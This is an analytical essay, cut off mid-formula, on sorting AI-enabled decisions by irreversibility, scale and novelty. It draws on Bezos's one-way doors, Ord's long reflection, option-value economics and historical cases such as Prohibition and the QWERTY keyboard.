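# Deciding which AI-enabled decisions need slow deliberation

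## Why sort decisions by how slowly they should be made

Triage of decisions means sorting them by how much deliberation each should get when people cannot deliberate fully on all of them. The word comes from emergency medicine, where staff who cannot treat everybody at once decide whom to treat first. In triage of decisions involving artificial intelligence (AI), most go to a fast track, where people or machines act at once under ordinary checks, and a few go to a slow track, where someone holds the decision back until people have thought it through. The gravest decisions wait, unlike the gravest patients in a hospital, whom staff treat first.

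An AI-enabled decision is a choice that an AI system makes, prepares or speeds up, or one that arises only because of what AI has made possible. When a bank's fraud model blocks a card payment and no employee looks at it, the system has made the decision. When a housing officer signs a refusal after reading a language model's recommendation, the system has prepared the decision. A parliament that has to settle whether a company may delete software that might be able to suffer faces a question that wouldn't exist without AI. The fraud model decides in a fraction of a second, while the parliament may need years, and a good method for sorting decisions about card payments won't necessarily work for questions that parliaments face.

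### The shortage of deliberation

Suppose a software agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a browser) takes a thousand steps in an hour, and its supervisor wants to spend one minute reviewing each. The review would take sixteen hours and forty minutes, or about two working days. She can approve steps without reading them, slow the agent to her own pace, or triage the steps by picking out those that deserve review. The figures are invented, but the problem gets worse with every agent she adds, because her time for review doesn't increase.

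*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of the shortage for whole societies. It asks the reader to imagine the scientific and political developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this version of history, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, the decision would have been quite different and much riskier.

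MacAskill and Moorhouse see a problem in some things speeding up more than others. If everything sped up equally, the same history would play out faster. But while machines can do research faster, people do not think, learn or talk to one another any faster, and many institutions keep to fixed calendars. Their second version of the thought experiment therefore keeps the century at a hundred years but has every person awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

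This argument includes no count of decisions or comparison of good ones with hurried ones, and Robert Kennedy's remark is one participant's recollection. AI can also supply thinking, so it might help people make the additional decisions it creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help a great deal, but still expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to set the limit. That seems right at least for choices that need people's consent. An AI system might draft a treaty in an afternoon, but the people it binds would still have to read it and argue over it.

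### One-way and two-way doors

The idea that some decisions should be made more slowly than others is older than the current worry about AI. Its best-known version comes from Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, in his letter to shareholders for 2015, which Fortune (2016) covered and Retail Week printed in full. Bezos wrote that some decisions, which he called Type 1, are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible", like one-way doors, and that a company should make them slowly and with much consultation. He thought most decisions are Type 2, or two-way doors, which can be reversed if the result is bad. Individuals or small groups with good judgment should make those quickly, he wrote.

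A one-way door in Bezos's sense is a decision that is both consequential and hard to reverse, though people who repeat the idea tend to leave out the requirement that it be consequential. Bezos also didn't say how quickly to make small decisions that can't be undone. That omission hardly matters in a company run by people, but it matters more when one AI system makes the same small, permanent decision a million times.

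The letter's preference for speed rests on simple arithmetic. Bezos told shareholders that a ten per cent chance of a hundredfold payoff is a bet to take every time. Such a bet returns ten times the stake on average, although it fails nine times out of ten. Amazon had failed with two earlier ventures, Auctions and zShops, before its Marketplace for outside sellers succeeded, and by 2015 those sellers accounted for close to half of the units sold on the site. But the arithmetic holds only if a failure loses no more than the stake, which is why two-way doors make it easier to be bold. If each failure also carries a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the company, the company has about a 40 per cent chance of surviving twenty such bets.

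Bezos thought either process did harm when used for the wrong kind of decision, but he wrote far more about overusing the heavy one. He complained that large organisations come to use it for nearly everything, which makes them slow, timid and less inventive. In a footnote, reproduced in Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos*, he wrote that companies that habitually use the light process for Type 1 decisions "go extinct before they get large". He called this case "less interesting" and conceded that it involved some survivorship bias. The Los Angeles Times, in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), reported only the complaint about too much process.

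The footnote deserves more weight than Bezos gave it. Anyone who surveys large companies will find plenty of needless caution and hardly any fatal haste, because companies destroyed by haste no longer exist. Such a survey therefore cannot establish which mistake is more common or which is worse. A business can at least study competitors that failed, but humanity has no competitors to study and would have no later chance to learn from an unrecoverable mistake of its own.

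The doctrine has lasted at Amazon. Bezos repeated in his next letter that a company should never use one process for all its decisions. His successor, Andy Jassy, restated the distinction between one-way and two-way doors in the letter for 2024 and said the vast majority of decisions are two-way. Neither gave a count. The claim is plausible for a retailer, but it gives no reason to expect the same proportion among the decisions a government faces because of AI.

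### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to all of humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). He proposed a strategy in three phases. Humanity would first reach what he called existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse is low and stays low. It would then enter the long reflection, a period for working out what kind of future would be best. It would start building that future only after the reflection.

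Ord meant for people to go on doing whatever was minor or plainly good during the long reflection, though the name suggests that everything would stop. Only bold steps that might permanently fix a large part of the future had to wait, and then only until people were confident enough of the broad shape of what they were aiming at. Read this way, the long reflection sorts decisions by speed, with nearly all made quickly and a handful of irrevocable ones made slowly.

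The reason to wait is that a civilisation can be badly wrong about morality without noticing. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by a colleague of MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that people who had settled the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them. It also gives an example from population ethics, which asks how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose N people each have welfare w, where anything above zero is a life somewhat worth living. Under totalism, their existence is worth N × w. Under a critical-level view, a life adds value only above some threshold c, so the population is worth N × (w − c). If w lies between zero and c, the first value is positive and the second negative, and both move further from zero as N grows. A civilisation that filled galaxies with barely happy minds would have done either enormous good or enormous evil, depending on a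 question that philosophers have not settled.

Critics doubt that humanity could ever reach the point where a long reflection could begin. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker points out that eliminating dangers such as pandemics and unaligned AI may take deep political changes, and that some versions of the proposal imagine people enhancing their own minds before they start to reflect. But whether humans should alter themselves is one of the main questions the reflection was supposed to settle. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* credits this objection to Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson. It concludes more broadly that nearly every measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe also closes off some options, so it may make no sense to split the future into a stage for safety and a later stage for thought.

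That is a good objection to the timetable, but a much weaker one to the rule that people should think hard before each irrevocable step, because the rule applies in any phase of history. If anything, it is a reason to sort choices one at a time rather than declare an era of reflection.

People also disagree about how long the deliberation would take. *For A Deep Reflection* accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, and expects that AI might fit more reflection into a few years than people could manage in that millennium. A reader's reply beneath the essay argues that AI systems are not good at truly creative thought, so reflection would run at human speed while the danger of extinction continued. The reader also argues that, however capable AI is, long chains of reasoning go wrong unless somebody checks them against experience, in ethics as elsewhere, so reflection should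 go on alongside expansion into space without holding it up for long. This second objection is a problem for any slow track, because the choices that most need deliberation are those where experience arrives too late to correct a mistake, and the deliberation therefore lacks its best check. Small trials, where they are possible, can supply some of that experience.

### Hard choices in quick succession

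Ord placed the great decisions after the danger had passed, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession" while the danger lasts. They call the developments that raise these decisions grand challenges, and how people handle each one greatly affects the value of present and future life. Their examples include AI systems seizing control, new weapons of mass destruction, rulers who no longer need human soldiers or officials, property claims in space, and the moral standing of digital minds.

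Their case for the rapid succession rests on growth rates. When they wrote, in March 2025, the computing power available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a system of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends increase the number of AI workers the world can run about 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows roughly 4 per cent. Once AI systems can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, total research effort would grow at a rate closer to that of the AI workers. In their model, a century of technological progress in one decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, it rises ten-million-fold. Even after raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, to allow for laboratory work and equipment that more thinking can't speed up, they judge a century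 of progress in a decade more likely than not.

The margin is wide, but it depends entirely on the assumption that AI will match human researchers across the board. They think this likely within two decades but admit that they cannot know when. Technical progress also doesn't lead to hard choices at a fixed rate. After a decade of discoveries in pure mathematics, governments might have very little to decide. Someone who rejects the forecast altogether still faces the supervisor's problem with her thousand steps, though not the larger version of it.

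### What to sort by, and how sorting fails

Three properties usually distinguish the choices that deserve slow deliberation: irreversibility, scale and novelty. A choice is irreversible to the degree that undoing it is impossible, or so expensive or slow that nobody realistically will. This is why keeping a choice open can be valuable in itself, which is known as option value. Scale is how many a choice affects, how badly and for how long, counting all the copies of one decision together. A choice is novel when people lack good past cases, or a settled moral judgment, to judge it by. The treatment of digital minds is novel in both ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that nobody knows what would make a machine conscious, or what death means for a being that can branch into several copies.

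The sorter is whatever assigns a choice to the fast or slow track, and may be a person, a rule, an institution or another AI system. It can miss a case by letting a consequential decision through on the fast track, or raise a false alarm by holding up a routine one. These are more general names for Bezos's two harms. For a sorter of given skill, reducing one error increases the other, because stricter sorting catches more of the dangerous choices but delays more of the harmless ones. Each error can also lead to more of the other. For example, a reviewer with two hundred trivial requests in her queue will read the serious one badly.

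False alarms are easier to notice than missed cases. People held up by a false alarm know it the same day and complain. When Jassy asked Amazon's employees for examples of needless bureaucracy, he received almost 1,000 emails and, by his own account, the company made more than 375 changes in response. Nobody complains about a missed case, because everyone involved believes the decision was routine, and the first sign of the error may be the damage it causes. An organisation that adjusts its sorting in response to complaints will therefore keep loosening it, whether or not that is wise.

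There are two simpler alternatives to triage. One is to slow everything by holding back the development or use of AI in general until deliberation can keep up. The other is to slow nothing and repair mistakes as they appear. Neither requires sorting decisions, which is an advantage because sorting is the part of triage most likely to fail.

Anyone who prefers triage has to build a procedure for sorting decisions. They first need to work out what makes a choice irreversible, how valuable it is to keep the choice open, and how to recognise such a choice beforehand. Scale and novelty need their own tests. Someone must then set the threshold between the fast and slow tracks, and to do that sensibly they need to know what is lost by delay and whether anything can substitute for it. They also need to know who will sort the decisions, how accurately those people sort, and how consequential steps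 pass for routine ones. Only after all these questions are answered is the procedure ready to try on actual decisions, from a single agent's next command to a choice that binds a whole society.

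## What makes a choice irreversible, and what keeping it open is worth

People mean different things when they call a choice irreversible, and they often don't say which. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) screened 996 scientific articles and found 91 that made substantial use of the words "reversible" or "irreversible". About three quarters of those never defined the words. Some researchers meant that a change was final, as extinction is, while others meant only that nobody could reverse it within a certain time, which might be decades or thousands of years. Triage needs a more definite meaning, because a sorter has to decide whether a particular choice counts as irreversible.

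### Four obstacles to going back

Some acts are physically impossible to undo. If a software agent overwrites the only copy of a family's photographs, no amount of money will bring them back. A company that publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone needs to run the model) can't take them back either, since it has no way to make strangers delete their copies.

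Far more often, a choice can be reversed, but doing so costs too much. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) pointed out that even a lost forest can be restored at a price, so it is usually more useful to ask how much reversal would cost. Reversing a change can cost far more than making it, because the change may persist after its cause is gone, an effect ecologists call hysteresis. For example, trees that have taken over a grassland may stay after the conditions that let them spread have ended. Similarly, an office that replaced its experienced staff with software doesn't get them back by cancelling the software.

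In other cases someone can easily reverse the decision itself, but only after it has done harm. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit. Three months later an official notices and takes ten minutes to restart the payments and add the arrears, but the landlord has already evicted the tenant.

The only people able to reverse a choice may also refuse to do so. For example, the US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before committing to it. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Judge Stephen Breyer argued that courts have good reason to halt projects when an agency has neglected this duty, because officials are less likely to abandon a nearly complete project than one they have just begun, whatever a later study finds. Sunstein treats this as a problem of irreversibility, even though whatever the agency had built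 could be demolished.

Refusal to reverse a choice is more dangerous when the choice gives power to the people who would have to reverse it. If a government put its army under AI systems that obeyed one person, that person could refuse to go back even if everyone else wanted to. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that sustains itself so strongly that later people cannot realistically change it.

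These obstacles need different remedies. A backup protects the photographs but doesn't help the evicted tenant, and a large repair budget won't make a ruler give up an army. Someone who sorts choices only by whether they can technically be undone will therefore let many bad ones through.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, except where reversal is physically impossible. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, proposed a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity and preclusion to absolute irreversibility. A change's position on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and how well something else can replace what it destroyed.

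The same choice can also fall at different points on the scale for different people. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asked whether each purely describes the world or partly evaluates it. A physicist can establish without any value judgment that a cold cup of tea won't reheat itself. But whether reversing a choice is too expensive depends on who has to pay. A bank can absorb a mistaken transfer of £50,000 that would close a family business for good. Even if the family survives the loss, it has less money left to reverse later mistakes.

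### Restoring what was lost, or paying for it

A bank that refunds a fraudulent payment fully reverses the customer's loss, because one pound is as good as another. An airline that makes a passenger miss a funeral can pay her compensation but can't reverse the loss, though both companies might record the matter as put right.

Sunstein bases one conception of irreversibility on this difference, and traces it to environmental ethics. Some losses are incommensurable, meaning that nothing of another kcan replace what was lost. One of his examples is the loss of a species of tiger. He adds that such goods are not infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect a beach, but they don't think of the beach and the money as the same sort of thing. The later *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) extends the idea to losses that people can remedy only in part, and to those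 where outsiders can never know whether the remedy was enough.

In *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), the US Supreme Court rejected lower courts' presumption that environmental harm is irreparable and that judges should normally stop whatever threatens to cause it. The Court told judges to balance the harms on both sides, while observing that money can seldom remedy an environmental injury. People triaging decisions could likewise treat a threat to something irreplaceable as a reason to examine a choice more closely, but not as sufficient reason to forbid it.

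People also disagree about when a replacement counts as restoration. Verbruggen defined reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". By that definition, replanting a forest reverses the felling if the new forest shelters the same species and holds the same water. But he recognised that the more people care about a thing's strict identity, the fewer substitutes they will accept. Sunstein gives the example of a wild river that people value for its origins and history. An artificial watercourse that carries just as much water might not replace it for them.

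For most of what software agents do, only function matters, so an identical copy can replace a deleted configuration file. This may not be true of digital minds. If a company deletes an AI system that might be able to suffer and later restarts it from a stored copy, all its functions return, but whether it is the same individual depends on what death means for a being with copies. Until someone settles that question, engineers can't know whether a backup makes the deletion reversible.

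### If every act is irreversible

An old difficulty with sorting decisions by irreversibility is that any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, so the criterion doesn't separate some acts from others. Time runs one way, and strictly speaking nobody ever undoes anything. Sunstein gives everyday examples. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. A couple may divorce easily, but they will still have been married for a while. A government can remove a highway, but it can't recover the month it spent building the road, when the land could have been used for something else.

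On one view, people who worry about irreversibility mean large, lasting changes for the worse. Sunstein notes that a lost wisdom tooth never grows back, yet nobody proposes special precautions for wisdom teeth. On this view, irreversibility amplifies harms that already matter, so 200 deaths from air pollution are worse than 200 illnesses. If so, irreversibility is not a separate criterion from scale, which already covers how badly a choice affects people and for how long, and using both in triage would count the same thing twice.

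Irreversibility seems to matter because of the value of the later options that an act removes. Every act removes some options, but most of them are worth very little. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon loses the chance to work then, but can work tomorrow, which is nearly as good. A patient who has a wisdom tooth removed loses little besides the option of having it out later. A child who learns to read can't easily become illiterate again, and has no reason to want to. An AI agent that overwrites the only copies of someone's photographs removes every future chance to look at them. All four acts are strictly irreversible, but only the last removes options of much value.

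This reply doesn't account for everything people dislike about irreversible harm. Suppose everybody knows that a new factory's fumes will kill 200 people, and that no discovery or improvement will ever change this. Keeping the decision open has no value, because nothing will happen that could change anyone's mind. The deaths are permanent, but the council should refuse the factory at once, so triage shouldn't set the decision aside for slow deliberation. The seriousness of a permanent harm and the value of keeping a choice open are therefore separate considerations, and only the second is a reason to take time.

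A more practical difficulty is that someone has to value the lost options, and doing that properly requires the careful study that triage is supposed to ration. Incommensurable goods make this harder still, since any figure for a species or a language will be rough. Whoever sorts the decisions therefore has to rely on quick signs that valuable options are at stake. In a simple enough case, though, anyone can calculate the value exactly, and the calculation shows what to look for.

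### Why irreversibility is a reason to wait

Two papers found that the usual way of weighing costs against benefits favors irreversible choices too much. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered a choice that Sunstein retells as one between keeping a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to loggers. Felling the trees would be irreversible, and the authorities didn't yet know what each use would be worth. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should reduce the expected benefit of felling to account for the options it destroys. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain figures with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

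An invented case shows how this happens. A town council can close its benefits office and let an AI system decide every claim. Count money and welfare in a single unit. The change would yield 10 this year. After that it will turn out either well, worth +50, or badly, worth −60, with equal chance. If it goes badly the council is stuck, because its staff will have scattered. A neighbouring town has already made the same change, so by next year everybody will know which case holds. The expected value of acting now is

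10 + ½ × 50 + ½ × (−60) = 5.

That is positive, so a council that looked only at the average would go ahead. If it waits, it gives up the 10. But next year it can make the change if the neighbour's results are good and drop the idea if they are bad, so the expected value of waiting is

½ × 50 + ½ × 0 = 25.

Waiting is worth five times as much as acting. The calculation uses each gamble's average value, with no penalty for risk. The advantage therefore comes entirely from being able to respond to the news, which the council can no longer do once it has acted.

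Economists measure this advantage in two ways. Quasi-option value, which grew out of the 1974 papers, is what learning is worth to someone who waits. If the council waited but expected no news, acting next year would lose 5 on average, so it would do nothing, for a value of 0. With news, waiting is worth 25, so the quasi-option value is 25 − 0 = 25. Economists associate the other measure, which comes from finance, with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It compares the best the council can do if it is free to wait and learn (25) with the best it can do if it must choose now or never (5), a difference of 20. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two measures relate, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) derives the exact relation in a two-period model like the council's.

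Confusing the two measures leads to bad arguments for delay. Suppose the change yielded 40 this year instead of 10. Acting now would be worth 35 and waiting would still be worth 25, so the council should act, even though the quasi-option value would also still be 25. Traeger's rule is that acting now is better only when its expected value exceeds the quasi-option value plus what the chance to act later would be worth without any news (here, nothing). An argument for delay therefore has to compare the value of the option it keeps open with what the delay gives up.

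Sunstein turned the economists' result into advice for governments. Many versions of the precautionary principle already mention irreversibility. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, states that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, but it doesn't specify how much those measures may cost. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should pay for the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option on a share.

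If the company selling the AI system insisted on an answer today, the council should pay at most 20 for a year's extension, because that is what keeping the choice open is worth. Sunstein accepts that the right premium depends on the details. He also accepts that irreversibility can be a reason against precaution and delay, since precautions use up money nobody can recover and waiting can do irreversible harm of its own.

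### How reversible is reversible enough

So far the council has had no way back. Suppose now that if the change goes badly it can reopen the office and repair the damage at a cost of r, instead of suffering the loss of 60. Acting now is then worth

10 + ½ × 50 − ½ × r = 35 − 0.5r.

Waiting is still worth 25, so acting now is better only if r is below 20.

| Reversal cost r | Acting now | Waiting | Better choice |
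|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 25 | Act |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | Act |
| 20 | 25 | 25 | Equal |
| 40 | 15 | 25 | Wait |
| 60 | 5 | 25 | Wait |

In this case, the change is therefore reversible enough to justify acting quickly only if undoing it costs no more than a third of the loss that reversal would avoid. A council that could undo the change for 40 could correctly call it reversible, but it still shouldn't hurry, because 40 is above that threshold.

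The same reasoning works for other figures. Let a be what the council gives up by waiting, and q the chance of the bad case. Acting now is better when a is greater than q × r, or equivalently when r is less than a/q, which here is 10/0.5, or 20. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a general rule of this kind for businesses: they should commit only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

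The formula leaves out the +50 because the council collects it either way, this year or next. A large benefit is therefore no reason to hurry unless delay would shrink it. People who want to act at once usually talk about how large the benefit will be, but they need to show how much would be lost by waiting.

The −60 matters only as a ceiling, since a council facing a larger repair bill would live with the failure. If the chance of failure is below one in six, a/q is more than 60, and the council should go ahead even if it can't reverse the decision. If reversal costs nothing, acting now beats waiting by exactly this year's 10, whatever the chance of failure. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes the general point that uncertainty gives a firm no reason to change the timing of a business investment it can reverse.

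It is easy to underestimate the reversal cost, r, which covers everything it takes to get back to an acceptable state, including money, time, authority and the harm that remains. Suppose reopening the office costs 12, and claimants whom the system wrongly refused suffer harm valued at 11 before anyone helps them. A finance department that counted only the 12 would recommend acting now, but r is 23, so the council should wait.

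The cost also changes over time, which Verbruggen's measure of revocability allows for. Former staff are easy to rehire after three months but hard after three years. The council should therefore compare 20 with the cost on the day it is likely to discover the failure, which may be much higher than the cost on the day after it acts.

The same formula can take account of people who refuse to reverse a choice. Let reversal cost only 10, but suppose there is a chance s that the next council, having staked its reputation on the system, won't reverse it. The expected cost of the bad case is then

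10 × (1 − s) + 60 × s = 10 + 50s,

which is below 20 only if s is below 0.2. A cheap reversal isn't enough if there is more than one chance in five that whoever controls it won't use it. When a software agent deletes a file that has a backup, that chance is close to zero. When a reversal needs a new treaty, or the consent of those who profit from the present arrangement, it may well be the largest part of the cost. A tool that estimates how easily an agent's commands can be undone could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to the choices of a whole society.

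### When waiting buys nothing

Without the neighbouring town, the council would learn nothing new by next year. Waiting would then be worth 0 and acting would still be worth 5, so the council should act, even though the change is just as irreversible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says in its account of cost-benefit analysis that quasi-option value requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Waiting can still be the better choice when the council isn't certain to learn anything. If the chance of news is p, waiting is worth 25p, which is more than 5 if p is above one in five. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online forum post, gives another good reason to delay, which is that the action itself may improve. For example, the AI system might make fewer errors next year.

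On a slow track, somebody usually has to produce the new information, whereas in the economists' models it arrives by itself. A council that holds the decision for a year without assigning anyone to study it gives up 10 and gains nothing. Even study may not resolve some questions. A society that waits for philosophers to agree on the value of barely happy lives is betting that they will agree, or at least narrow their disagreement.

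Sometimes the council can learn only by acting. Economists call this dependent learning, and it can be a reason to start small instead of waiting. Suppose no other town has tried the system, and the council hands over a tenth of its claims. It gains 1 this year. If the system works, the council extends the change to the rest and gets the full 50. If not, it loses 6. The expected value is 1 + 25 − 3 = 23, nearly as good as waiting for free news and far better than acting in full. The calculation assumes that a tenth of the claims is enough to show whether the system works, and that the trial doesn't commit the council to handing over the rest. The second assumption would fail if the vendor required the whole office to close before the trial.

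The 1974 result also has technical limits. It holds for all-or-nothing choices and for cases where benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development. When the choice is how much to do and the benefits aren't proportional, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less at one time in exchange for more at another. The effect is therefore a good presumption for sorting choices, though it has exceptions.

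The people who benefit from keeping an option open also don't always bear the burden of doing so. Sunstein warns that this burden may fall mostly on those least able to bear it. If the AI system would have decided claims faster, the claimants suffer much of the harm from waiting, while the council gets the credit for prudence.

All these calculations assume that next year's council will know more than this year's but want the same things. Over decades, values also change. The argument for a long reflection relies on values improving. If they do, open options are worth more than new facts alone would make them, because wiser people will be using them. If values get worse, the same options let later people do harm. Sunstein calls what people gain by giving up flexibility "precommitment value". Ulysses gained it by having himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens,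 and a society can gain it by adopting a constitution that limits its freedom to change course.

A choice may change the values of the people who would have to reverse it. Suppose a country lets AI companions replace most human friendship, and its people later come to regard this as perfectly good. The choice has gone badly by the standards of those who made it, but the only people who could reverse it refuse to, because by their own standards there is nothing to reverse. Anyone estimating r, or the loss it is supposed to avoid, first has to decide whose standards to use.

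## Recognizing irreversibility before the choice is made

A council that knows how hard a decision would be to reverse can work out whether to wait. But it has to estimate that difficulty before it acts, when nobody has tried to go back and the old arrangements are still in place, so going back looks easier than it will be. People also sometimes make the opposite mistake of believing a change is permanent, then undo it within a few years.

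### How the way back closes

Some systems show little sign of strain until they cross a threshold, and then change abruptly. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of dry land where plants thin out into patches as the climate dries, then vanish. Bringing the plants back may take more rain than would have saved the last patches. An official who waited for obvious damage would therefore act too late. An office can fail in a similar way if its experienced staff leave one at a time, with no visible effect until the last person who understands appeals resigns.

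Dependence also builds up after people adopt something. The economic history article *path dependence* describes how a railway's gauge (the distance between its rails) outlasts any piece of equipment that uses it. Once companies have built their lines, they are reluctant to change gauge unless their neighbours do too, so a change requires coordinating with other companies as well as moving the rails. The first line had no neighbours when it opened, so its owners could have changed the gauge without consulting anyone.

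A change can also give people a reason to oppose reversing it. If a council hands its benefits claims to an AI system, the vendor will want to keep its contract, and the manager who ran the project will want to protect their reputation. Neither had a reason to oppose a reversal before the system was adopted. They are also likely to know the most about the system, so the council will probably ask them whether to keep it.

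Sometimes people want to reverse a decision but no longer know how. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew the work had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the records they had, but the product was faulty until they discovered that it needed an impurity that had been in the original ingredients. The original workers hadn't known about the impurity, so even careful notes would have left it out.

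### A tax that stayed and a ban that went

In 1842 the British prime minister Robert Peel brought back income tax for three years. People had good reason to believe it would be temporary, because earlier governments had levied the tax to pay for wars with France and Parliament had abolished it in 1816. But Peel used the money to cut duties on hundreds of imported goods. To end the tax, his successors would have had to restore those duties or find the money elsewhere. In 1853 William Gladstone, then chancellor, announced a plan to end it by 1860, but the Crimean War intervened. Britain still has an income tax, which by law expires every year unless Parliament renews it.

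The United States made the opposite mistake about alcohol, treating a reversible decision as permanent. The Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1919, banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks. Thirteen of the 48 states could block a repeal, and the country had never repealed a constitutional amendment. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, a senator behind the ban, said a repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Congress proposed the repeal in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by December.

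The Depression had made the jobs and tax revenue from alcohol attractive, and Congress asked the states to hold special conventions on repealing Prohibition, which kept the decision away from state legislators who feared the temperance lobby. Repeal also faced less opposition because bootleggers, who profited most from the ban, could hardly campaign for it in public. The policy itself proved easy to reverse, although repeal couldn't undo the deaths from poisoned alcohol.

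The legal form of each measure was misleading about how hard it would be to reverse. The tax had an expiry date but lasted because the state came to depend on it. The ban was part of the constitution, but much of the country came to want it gone. These two cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how often people make either mistake, but they do show that a sorter who reads only the legal text can make both.

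### The keyboard dispute

Even in hindsight, people may disagree about whether a change locked anyone in. The best-known dispute is over QWERTY, the usual English keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes its history as an accident that became permanent. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter because its typebars (the metal arms that carry the letters) kept jamming. Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were soon selling typewriters without typebars, some with a more sensible layout.

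In David's account, Remington's keyboard layout became dominant because of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and suited that layout from the start. Firms wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that most firms owned, so each choice of a layout made others more likely to choose it. David compared this to repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. If a colour's advantage grows strongly enough as it spreads, the balls eventually become almost entirely one colour. An observer can know this at the start without knowing which colour it will be.

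Makers adopted the layout typists already knew, because they could change their keyboards cheaply and typists couldn't cheaply retrain. The industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, just as better machines were removing the original reason for it. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His evidence included wartime US Navy experiments with a rival layout, which August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in the 1930s. The retrained typists in those experiments repaid the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work.

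*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments, the ergonomic research and the early competition between layouts, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. The encyclopedia entry *Dvorak keyboard layout* describes a supporting experiment that Earle Strong ran for the US General Services Administration. His typists needed 100 hours on Dvorak to regain their old speed. He then trained them further while an equally able group practised on QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) criticized newspapers and academic journals for still repeating the story of QWERTY's inferiority as fact.

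Others dispute that the QWERTY layout was an accident. The economist Neil Kay notes that two typebars were likely to jam if they sat side by side and a typist struck them in quick succession. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, he used the arrangement of typebars in an 1896 Remington to count how often such pairs of letters occur in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. QWERTY produced 158 risky pairs, Dvorak 5,099 and alphabetical order 9,649. Kay concluded that QWERTY was close to the best possible design for those machines.

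His count shows that Sholes chose well, but not that the layout was still the best choice after typewriters stopped jamming, so it leaves much of David's argument unrefuted. Liebowitz and Margolis weaken that argument more. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that their way of classifying such cases was of limited use and could mislead people about policy, but this doesn't show that Dvorak is faster.

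Both sides of the QWERTY debate accept that the layout lasted, but they disagree about whether it kept out a better one. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right that it didn't, someone who predicted in 1890 that the layout would become permanent would have been correct, but spending a year deliberating over it would still have been a waste. The permanence of a choice is therefore weak evidence that people should have taken longer to make it.

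### Warning signs before abrupt change

Scheffer and colleagues argue that many systems show a warning sign, which they call critical slowing down, before they cross a threshold. A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance, but it returns more slowly as a threshold approaches because the pull back towards that state weakens. Where this sign appears, people could watch for it instead of predicting the threshold.

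In their simplest model, a random shock hits the system at regular intervals. Let y be its distance from its usual state. Then

next y = α × current y + shock.

The number α is near 0 if the system recovers fully between shocks and near 1 if it hardly recovers at all. If the shocks have variance σ² (a measure of how widely they spread), the fluctuations in y have variance

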